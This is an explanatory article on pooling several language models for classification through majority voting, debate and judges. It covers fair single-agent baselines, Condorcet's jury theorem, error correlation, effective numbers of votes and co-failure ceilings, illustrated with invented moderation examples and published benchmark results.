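# Multi-Agent LLM Debate and Voting for Classification: When Several Models Beat One

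## The task, the baselines and the ways to pool answers

Multi-agent classification uses several large language models (LLMs), or several runs of one model, to choose a single label for an item from a fixed set. The item may be a post whose stance a researcher wants to record, a message that a platform must allow or remove, or an email that may be phishing. Each agent, a language model with its prompt, produces a label and usually a reason. A counting rule or a further model then combines the agents' answers into one label. The methods range from a simple vote to debates in which agents read one another's reasons and revise their own. Nearly all of them cost more than asking one model once, so the practical question is whether the extra calls improve the labels. The answer depends heavily on which single-agent result is used for comparison.

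### Labels and scores

The gold label is the label that counts as correct for an item. Human experts or a majority of several annotators usually set it, but sometimes a program can. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small language models labeled other models' solutions to test questions as correct or incorrect, and a program set the gold label by checking the final answers. No program can do this for offensiveness, so the gold label depends on human annotators, and any disagreement among them makes it less reliable.

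Accuracy is the share of items on which the predicted label matches the gold label. It can be misleading when one label is rare. If ten of 100 comments are offensive, a classifier that always answers "not offensive" has 90% accuracy but misses every offensive comment.

Macro-F1 makes failure on a rare label visible. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items with that true label that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If about 90% of items are not offensive, a classifier that always answers "not offensive" gets an F1 of about 0.95 on that label and 0 on "offensive", for a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

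Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their label frequencies but assigned labels at random. The lazy classifier scores 0. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) compared a model's right-or-wrong judgements of answers with human labels. The two agreed on 50 of 60 answers (83.3%), but kappa was only 0.645, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 53%.

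### One comment, six set-ups

Suppose the task is to label a comment under a local news story as "offensive" or "not offensive". The comment reads, "Nobody from Millbrook can park. Nobody from Millbrook can read the sign either." Some annotators would see a joke about a rival town, and others would see an insult to a group. The comment and the outcomes below are invented, but the numbers of model calls are realistic.

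- A direct prompt, one call. The prompt names the two labels, shows the comment and asks for one of them. The model answers "not offensive".
- A prompt with worked examples, one call. The same model first sees eight labelled comments, one of them a jibe at the inhabitants of a city with the label "offensive". It now answers "offensive". The call has a longer input, but it is still one call.
- Self-consistency, seven calls. The model writes a short reason and then a label, seven times over. Because it picks its words partly at random, the runs differ. Four end in "offensive" and three in "not offensive", so the majority label is "offensive".
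- A vote of different models, three calls. Three models from different developers each answer once, without seeing the others. Two choose "not offensive", which wins.
- A debate, six calls. The same three models give the same first answers. Each then receives the other two answers with their reasons and answers again. One model switches after reading that the remark covers everyone in the town, and the final vote is two to one for "offensive".
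- Advocates with a judge, three calls. One agent must argue that the comment is offensive and another that it is not. A judge, a third agent, reads both cases and picks "not offensive". If each advocate also gets a reply to the other, the count rises to five.

Three of the set-ups give one label and three give another. Ranking them requires a set of comments with gold labels, not just one comment. The fourth and fifth set-ups share their first three calls. Any debate that starts from independent answers therefore contains a vote, and a researcher can score that vote without more model calls to see what the discussion added.

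Call counts also vary with the stopping rule. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) describe a debate algorithm that stops as soon as all agents give the same answer, allows up to five rounds of revision, and falls back on a majority vote if the agents still disagree. With three agents, a comment takes three calls if they agree immediately and eighteen if they go through all five rounds. Debate can also be slower than voting because the calls in a vote can run in parallel, while, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out, each round of a debate must wait for the one before.

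### The common pipeline

Most of these designs follow one pipeline. The designer chooses each agent's model, prompt and assigned viewpoint, and each agent then answers alone. In some designs, the agents next exchange answers or reasons for one or more rounds, but voting skips this step. Finally, a rule or a judge decides the label. An advocate design differs at the start because its agents are assigned the positions they defend.

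Two reviews divide the debate literature in similar ways. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, distinguishes the agents' profiles, who talks to whom, and how the agents reach a decision. He finds three main decision methods: majority voting, a judge, and consensus. He adds that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority". Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, sort 141 studies, containing 151 distinct designs, by participants, interaction and agreement. They count a design as debate only if two or more AI agents discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes self-reflection by one agent and one-way feedback.

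In 81.5% of the designs Motger and colleagues counted, all agents run on the same model, and in 72.2% every agent can see every other agent. Of the 97 designs with a formal rule for settling the answer, 46.4% use a majority vote, 20.6% wait for consensus, 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments and 5.2% use a weighted vote. Most of the rest score or average the answers. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted the standard design by convention, without systematic comparison. A debate involves about a dozen design choices, and results from different studies are hard to compare when papers don't report all of them.

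Classification is a smaller part of this literature than mathematics and general reasoning, but it does appear in work on fake news, spam, phishing, hate speech and safety labels. Srivastava and colleagues mention PREDICT, a method in which agents debate hate speech while reasoning under different guidelines. Much of the evidence on pooling comes from tasks where a correct answer can be worked out, and it may not carry over to classifying a comment about Millbrook.

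### What a panel has to beat

A panel's accuracy means little without a single-agent baseline, and five are common. The plain prompt is one model asked directly, once. The best prompt is one model given the strongest instructions and examples the researchers could find. The average member is the mean accuracy of the panel's agents working alone, and the best member is the most accurate of them. The fifth baseline gives one model as many calls as the panel used, usually by sampling it repeatedly and taking the majority label.

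Suppose a team already uses model B for moderation. It tries a three-call vote of models A, B and C, all with the direct prompt, and the vote labels 82% of a large test set correctly. Alone, A scores 85%, B 80% and C 72%.

| Standard | Baseline (invented figures) | Baseline accuracy | Panel at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | B, direct prompt, one call | 80% | passes by 2 points |
| Average member | mean of A, B and C, one call each | 79% | passes by 3 points |
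| Same number of calls | B, direct prompt, vote over three samples | 81% | passes by 1 point |
| Best prompt | B with worked examples, one call | 84% | fails by 2 points |
| Best member | A, direct prompt, one call | 85% | fails by 3 points |

The team could truthfully report that its panel beats the model it had been using, even when that model gets three calls. But it would do better to switch to A and make one call per comment. The standards can also be combined, and the hardest single-agent baseline to beat here would be A with worked examples and three samples.

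Published results also shift with the choice of baseline. Kim had a model write a final answer after reading candidate answers from two different models, on questions that require facts from several documents. These are open questions rather than label choices, but the same point about baselines applies. The two-candidate version beat a control with the same candidate in both slots by 9.3 points, but beat a control with one candidate and one empty slot by only 1.0 point. It scored 3.0 points below the same model answering with no candidates. The last two differences are within the margin of error, so the apparent benefit depends on using the first control.

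Laddha and colleagues tested judges on a two-label task, with 64,824 judgments per configuration. They took their five best judges, whose accuracies average 89.0%, and tried all ten possible three-judge votes. The best vote reached 89.61%, about half a point above that average, but the best single judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, reached 89.55%. The 0.06-point difference is half the standard error, and the panel was chosen as the best of ten, so it effectively tied with its best member.

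Identifying the best member requires gold labels, and choosing it on the test items inflates its score. A fair comparison picks the member on one set of labelled items and scores it on another. Many papers do not compare against the best member at all. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that most earlier work on multi-agent systems showed gains over single-model outputs without rigorous comparison to strong baselines that select among individual answers or models.

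Giving each system the same number of model calls only roughly equalizes computation, because a debating agent must also read what the others wrote. Some researchers therefore count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes its comparison this way. When tokens aren't matched, a panel can use more of them and still score lower. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), one agent scored 83.4% on questions about legal contracts with about 670 generated tokens per item, while panels of three reached at most 80.6% with 1,700 or more.

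*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses a typical recent set of baselines: one direct answer, a vote over seven samples, and three agents that debate for two rounds before voting. The direct answer covers the plain prompt, and the seven-sample vote uses close to the same number of model calls as the debate, but no baseline uses the best prompt.

### Origins and first results

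Pooling judgments is much older than language models. In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows. In the 1990s machine-learning researchers built ensembles, groups of trained classifiers whose outputs they combined. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby related an ensemble's error to the disagreement among its members in 1994.

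Self-consistency applies voting to a single language model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers for each question, each with written-out reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. Their main baseline was one answer from the same model with the same reasoning prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

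They also tested tasks with fixed labels, where the choice of prompt mattered a good deal. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a standard prompt without reasoning scored 84.8% in one call, and a single answer with reasoning scored 79.1%. Self-consistency with 40 samples scored 86.3%, which is 7.2 points above the single answer with reasoning and 1.5 points above the standard prompt.

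Debate in its now standard form came a year later, in a preprint of May 2023. In the conference version, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), several copies of one model first answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' full responses, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This step can repeat, and if the copies still disagree at the end, the majority answer is used. Most experiments used three copies and two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round.

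Du and colleagues compared debate with three baselines: a single answer, a single agent that checks its own answer, and a majority vote over six answers, the same number that three agents produce over two rounds of debate. All ran on GPT-3.5 with the same starting prompt.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Single answer | With self-check | Vote of six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
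| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

MMLU is the closest of these to classification, because the model picks one of four options. Debate gained 7.2 points there over a single answer and 4.1 over the vote, which was added for this task after the 2023 preprint. Much of the gain seems to have come from agents reading one another's reasons. When they saw only final answers, debate accuracy fell to 63.0%, slightly below that of a single answer.

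Each figure for MMLU and GSM8K comes from only 100 questions, with a standard error of about four points, so neither of debate's leads over the vote is convincing by itself. The GSM8K lead has more support, because debate beat the vote on all three sets of problems that Du and colleagues tried, by an average of 5.7 points. Later researchers have often found smaller gains from debate, and Srivastava and colleagues saw only minimal gains when they used the original debate prompt with open models.

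In the same experiments, adding eight worked examples to the prompt raised a single agent's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 81%, level with the six-answer vote under the plain prompt. Debate also improved with the examples, reaching 89%, and still led when every method used them.

The agents in the main experiments were copies of one model with one prompt, so the average agent and the best agent were in effect the same baseline. The two baselines differed in a short test that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17. The pair beat its better member by three problems, but with so few problems the margin could easily be luck.

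## How majority voting gains accuracy and how shared errors remove the gain

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual agents when they make mistakes on different items, because the agents that are right can outvote the one that is wrong. If all the agents make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the size of the gain in the ideal case, where agents share mistakes only by chance. The panels of language models that researchers have measured gain much less than this.

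### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two labels. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters are statistically independent, so one voter's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. For an odd number k of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

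Here j is the number of voters who are right, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of k. Under the three assumptions, this probability rises toward 1 as k grows.

If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With nine such voters, each right 68% of the time, the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right answers are 0.192, 0.272, 0.248, 0.132 and 0.031, so the majority is right with probability of about 0.875.

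When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and with nine such voters it is right only 26.7% of the time. So if every model misreads a certain kind of joke six times in ten, adding models makes the panel misread it more often.

With more than two labels, the label with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. For voting to help, the correct label must be the agents' most likely choice. With three labels, an agent can be right more than a third of the time, and so beat random guessing, without meeting that condition. If each of three independent agents picks the correct label with probability 0.45 and each wrong label with probability 0.275, and a random draw settles ties, their vote is right 49.3% of the time. More agents would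 raise that figure. If the agents still pick the correct label with probability 0.45 but pick one wrong label with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.05, the vote of three is right 44.8% of the time. That is slightly less than one agent alone, and a very large panel would almost always be wrong.

### Why separate answers are not independent

Agents' votes can't be assumed independent just because the agents don't see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that don't influence one another can still go wrong together through common causes, such as shared evidence or shared concepts. Language models that label the same comment all read the same words, and their training texts probably overlap a good deal.

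Differences in item difficulty alone can produce this dependence. Suppose 80% of comments are straightforward and 20% are misleading. Each of nine agents is right with probability 0.80 on a straightforward comment and 0.20 on a misleading one, and within each kind their votes are independent. Each agent's overall accuracy is 68%. The majority vote is right on 98.0% of the straightforward comments but only 2.0% of the misleading ones, for a total of 78.8%, compared with 87.5% if the votes were independent across all comments. Adding more agents could not raise the total above 80%, the share of straightforward comments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the facts limit a group's accuracy, however large the group is.

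In an early application of the theorem to language models, *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) inferred that the models were not independent because voting brought almost no gain. They extended the theorem to several labels, assuming that a voter who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong labels. They had models classify financial headlines as positive, negative or indecisive. An algorithm had set the gold labels, which were linked to the next day's market returns. The first panel combined GPT-3.5 with two much smaller models, FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, all further trained on such headlines. Alone, the three had F-scores between 0.49 and 0.51, and their vote only matched the best of them. A vote of all the models, with and without the extra training, scored 0.01 higher. By comparison, a vote of three independent agents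 that are each right half the time, with their errors spread evenly, would be right about 56% of the time.

Lefort and colleagues judged that the theorem's other conditions held, so they concluded that independence had failed. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and headlines may contain too little information about the next day's market for any model to do much better. They also state as a corollary that a vote of dependent classifiers should not beat its best member. This does not follow, because independence is sufficient for a gain but not necessary. The nine agents in the example above are dependent, and their vote still beats each of them by almost 11 points.

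### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

The error correlation of two agents directly measures how much their errors overlap. Each agent has an error vector, with a 1 for every item where its label differs from the gold label and a 0 for every item where it matches. The error correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. It is 0 if the agents' errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if the agents are wrong on exactly the same items.

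Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that links the correlation r to the share of items that two agents both get wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two agents are each wrong on 32% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10.2% of items. A correlation of 0.391 between their errors raises that to 18.7%.

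For a whole panel, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples converts the mean correlation over all pairs into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent error scores, each with variance v, has variance v/k. Correlation between the scores multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation. The effective number is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance.

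With nine agents and a mean correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. A hundred agents with the same mean correlation would give 2.52. The result stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, for any number of agents.

The effective number of votes doesn't predict accuracy, because the formula doesn't include how often the agents are right. In the example with straightforward and misleading comments, the error correlation is 0.26 and the nine votes count as 2.9 independent votes, yet voting still raises accuracy a good deal.

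### Nine judges, two effective votes

The correlation of 0.391 was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labeled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Each item had been labeled by 100 people, and their most common label was treated as the correct answer.

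Kohli then simulated a panel of the same judges with independent errors. For each gold label, such as "neutral", Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label. The simulation drew each judge's vote from these frequencies, independently of the other votes, and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times per item. Kohli also used a fourth dataset, RewardBench, to check a different kind of task, in which the judge picks the better of two responses.

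| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best member (%) | Simulated independent panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The simulated panel does better on MNLI than the nine voters in the two-label example because wrong votes can split between two labels, so the correct label can win with only four of nine votes. The real panel fell 22 points short of the simulation on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI. It beat its best MNLI member, Qwen3-32B, by 0.2 points, but this lead is too small to be meaningful because an arbitrary rule settled ties on 11 items. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel.

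The judges often make errors on the same items. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, a co-failure rate of 5.1%. If their errors were independent, all nine would be right on about 29 items and wrong on almost none. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

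Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' word choices more random made little difference, leaving the MNLI panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first raised their mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered panel accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies helped only slightly. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. The stable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel.

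### How much of the correlation is item difficulty?

Some items are hard for everyone, and this alone makes errors coincide. To account for this, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed and split the items into three groups, from least to most disputed. The simulation drew each vote from the judge's label frequencies within the item's group, so the 94.0% in the table includes this adjustment. On MNLI, shared difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap. With ten groups, it explained 13.5%, and between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained across the datasets.

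A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept every judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges' errors. After shuffling, the mean correlation was about 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near the observed 0.391.

These tests rule out difficulty for people as the main cause, but they don't rule out items that are clear to people and misleading to models. If human disagreement doesn't reveal which items those are, grouping by it cannot remove their effect. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, similarly note that clustered errors in their data show that independence fails, but not why. The cause doesn't affect the vote's accuracy on those items, but it does affect the remedy. A more varied panel might correct errors caused by habits its models share, but not errors on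 a comment whose wording misleads every model.

### Three objections to the nine-judge result

Kohli's items are unusually ambiguous. The sample took equal numbers from the three levels of human disagreement, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. This probably inflates the correlation between judges, who can easily lean the same way on a disputed item. Human labels show how large the effect might be. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, they counted as 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws were independent within each item, so ambiguity accounts for the whole shortfall from ten. The nine models still did much worse, reaching only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose gold labels do not come from a vote of annotators.

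Using the human majority as the gold label creates a related problem. If 49 people choose "neutral" and 47 choose "contradiction", a judge that answers "contradiction" is marked wrong even though its answer is reasonable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong label. Some of the shared errors are therefore readings that many people would accept. Li and colleagues avoided using a single gold label by comparing the spread of labels from 32 models with the spread among the 100 people. The models matched the human spread about as closely as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These numbers are somewhat higher than Kohli's but far below 32.

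The comparison with the best member is the weakest part of the result, because Kohli chose that member by its score on the test items. But even if all nine judges were equally good, choosing the highest score on 1,000 items would inflate it by less than two points on average. This inflation is too small to explain the 6.5-point loss on SNLI, though the 2.5-point loss on AlphaNLI is less certain. The best judge also changed from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a team without its own labeled items would not have known which to use.

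Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Average member (%) | Best member (%) | Majority of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 90.6 | 93.5 | 93.0 |

The effective number of votes was low again, but the panel did not always lose to its best member. On SNLI the panel beat its best member by 1.2 points, even though that member again had the advantage of being selected using the test items. The MNLI figure implies a mean error correlation of about 0.49, higher than Kohli's 0.39, though this pool contains up to five models from one company. In a further test, 32 models judged whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic, and their votes were equivalent to only 1.68 independent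 votes. This task is much closer to judging the comment about Millbrook.

### Why panels still beat their average member

In all three rows of that table, the vote beat the average member by between 2.4 and 5.3 points. In Kohli's MNLI panel, the members' mean accuracy was 67.5% and the vote reached 72.0%. Beating the average member is much easier than beating the best one, and the invented moderation panel from the previous section shows why. Models A, B and C were right on 85%, 80% and 72% of comments, and their vote was right on 82%. Suppose that every 100 comments divide as follows by the number of models that labeled them correctly.

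| Models with the right label | Comments | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 65 | right |
| Two | 17 | right |
| One | 8 | wrong |
| None | 10 | wrong |

When two of the three models are right, the vote gets full credit and the average member gets two thirds. When only one is right, the vote gets nothing and the average member gets one third. With two models right on 17% of items and only one right on 8%, the vote therefore leads the average by one third of the difference, or 3 points. The vote has a lead whenever two models are right more often than only one is, which is likely if the models are reasonably accurate.

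The vote beats A only if B and C together correct A more often than they wrongly overrule it. Suppose they are both right on 4 of the comments that A gets wrong, and both wrong on 7 that A gets right. The vote then ends up 3 points below A. Correlated errors hurt because B and C rarely correct A if they tend to fail on the same comments. A large accuracy gap also hurts because weaker models more often overrule A when it is right.

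The best-known case for panels fits this account. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 vote on whether answers to factual questions were correct. The panel's agreement with human judgments, measured by kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on three question sets, between 0.02 and 0.03 above its members' average each time. The panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two sets and trailed it by 0.006 on the third.

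The main comparison in that work was between the panel and a single GPT-4 judge, which cost seven to eight times as much and scored lower on all three sets. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline for this task. On the first set its kappa was 0.627, lower than that of any panel member. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised it to 0.725, which closed most of the gap to the panel's 0.763.

Some panels beat their best member despite strongly correlated errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a vote of three classifiers that identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same model but give it different examples or different stretches of the meeting. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and the vote reached 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 94%, so correlation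 removed most of the possible gain. The vote still beat the best classifier by one point because the three were about equally accurate.

In a larger example from Amazon, *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether a product description supports a stated attribute, contradicts it or leaves it open. The resulting 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, none was more accurate than the majority vote, which was 95.0% accurate over 12,726 products. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

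The gold labels, however, favored the majority. Each product already had a label from the process that generated the data. When the majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it as gold without human review, so any judge that dissented counted as wrong. An expert decided the rest and also checked 400 of the accepted labels, overturning 12. None of those 12 were among the 100 checked labels on which all 21 judges had agreed. Unanimity was a better sign of correctness here than on Kohli's ambiguous sentences, and the labels seem mostly correct. But we can't tell from them how far the majority would beat its best member if people who had not seen the vote assigned the gold labels.

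## Choosing the models: strength, difference and the items every model misses

A team building a panel can usually choose from more models than it wants to run. The most accurate models tend to fail on the same items, and models with different errors are often weaker. The number of items that every model gets wrong limits how much any choice can gain.

### The co-failure ceiling

The co-failure rate β is the share of items that every panel member gets wrong. Any rule that always outputs one of the members' answers also gets these items wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β.

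Plain votes, weighted votes, routers and cascades are all rules of this kind. A router sends each item to the model that seems best suited to it, and a cascade runs a cheap model first and a stronger one only if the first answer seems uncertain. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that can write its own label, or to a debate in which agents switch to a label that none of them chose at first.

An imaginary selector that picks a correct member whenever there is one would reach the ceiling exactly. Researchers call it the oracle. Its lead over the best member is the room that a panel leaves for improvement:

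room = (1 − β) − accuracy of the best member

In the invented moderation panel, all three models were wrong on 10 of every 100 comments, so a vote among them could be at most 90% accurate. Model A alone was right on 85, so voting could improve on it by at most 5 points. The actual vote was 82% accurate, 3 points below Model A.

The ceiling comes from older research on combining classifiers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) turns it into a test that a team can run before building anything. Every model answers the same labeled sample, and the team estimates β, the share of items that all of them miss. The lower end of a confidence interval for β gives an upper limit on what any vote or router could gain. If that limit is too small to justify the extra calls, the team can decide not to build the system.

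### Equal correlations, different ceilings

The error correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. In each of the two invented panels below, there are three models, and each model is right on 80 of 100 comments. Any two models in the same panel are both wrong on 8 comments, so their error correlation is 0.25.

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 62 | 56 |
| Two right | 18 | 36 |
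| One right | 18 | 0 |
| None right | 2 | 8 |
| Co-failure rate β | 2% | 8% |
| Ceiling | 98% | 92% |
| Majority vote | 80% | 92% |

For three or more models, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate β, the share of items that every model gets wrong. Chen proves this with two panels that have the same pairwise correlations, though β is 0 in one and 25% in the other. A team therefore has to count the all-wrong items directly.

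The panel with the lower ceiling has the better vote. An identity in Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, explains why. Let B be the accuracy of the best of three members, D the average share of items that two members both get wrong, and F the share that all three get wrong. An item that exactly two models miss counts toward one pair, and an item that all three miss counts toward all three pairs. Exactly two models are therefore wrong on 3(D − F) of the items, and the vote is wrong on 3(D − F) + F = 3D − 2F. Its gain over the best member is

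gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

This gives 1 − 0.80 − 0.24 + 0.04 = 0 for panel X and 1 − 0.80 − 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.12 for panel Y. With accuracy and pairwise overlap held fixed, a higher co-failure rate improves the vote, because shared errors do less harm when they are concentrated on a few items. A low β leaves room for a good selector to help, but a vote may still gain nothing.

### How much room current models leave

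Chen measured the ceiling in June 2026. The core tests used 15 models from nine providers on two sets of questions. One set mixed four fairly easy benchmarks, and the other was MMLU-Pro, which has harder exam questions. A wider pool held 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models, but not every model answered every set.

| Questions | Models | Best member (%) | Oracle (%) | Missed by every model |
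|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 15 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 16 of 480 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 85.0 | 97.0 | 6 of 200 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6 | 94.8 | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5 | 92.1 | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 84.6 | 100.0 | 0 of 130 |

The estimates of β rest on very few items, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 1.1% to 6.4% for MMLU-Pro and from 2.6% to 17.6% for programming. The room for improvement over the best member is more certain, at 4.4 points on the mixed set (interval 2.7 to 6.2) and 12.0 points on MMLU-Pro (interval 7.5 to 15.5).

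The four routers that Chen tried on the mixed set achieved almost none of this possible gain. A simple statistical model that used the question's words and subject scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. A stronger model that predicted each member's chance of being right did slightly worse than the best member, and one that predicted the best model directly lost more than the oracle could have gained. The fourth router was GPT-5-mini, which read each question along with a description of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the best model overall, so it gained nothing.

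Chen's explanation is that the text of a question contains little information about which model will be right when the strong ones disagree. That fits the results, but 480 questions are not many to train a router on, and no router was tested on the wider pool. A larger set of labeled items from one narrow task might give a router more to learn from.

Chen also tested how well a standard statistical model could predict β from the pairwise correlations. On MATH-500, it predicted that all 67 models would miss the same 2.1% of questions, but the true figure was 5.2%. The shortfall grew with the size of the pool, which suggests that there are some questions that every model gets wrong. However, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that the same kind of statistical model closely reproduced how often 12 models failed together on true-or-false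 medical questions. The two results may be compatible, since Turkmen and colleagues used a much smaller pool and questions that a model can get right by luck.

### Fixed labels and lucky answers

Answer format has a large effect on β. Chen removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond questions, had 18 models write their own answers, and used a panel of five language models to grade them. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the co-failure rate was about zero. The count of 10 depends on the grading rule, and ranges from 3 if one approving grader is enough to count an answer as correct to 19 if all five must approve.

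Some of the difference comes from guessing. If 15 models choose at random among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so their oracle accuracy would be 98.7% by chance alone. The problem is worse with two labels. A program that always answers "offensive" and another that always answers "not offensive" together have a co-failure rate of zero and an oracle accuracy of 100%. In classification, high oracle accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a panel contains useful knowledge, but low oracle accuracy still shows that voting and routing can add little.

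Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while the majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. They conclude that the models collectively contain the answers, but that shared errors keep a vote from finding them.

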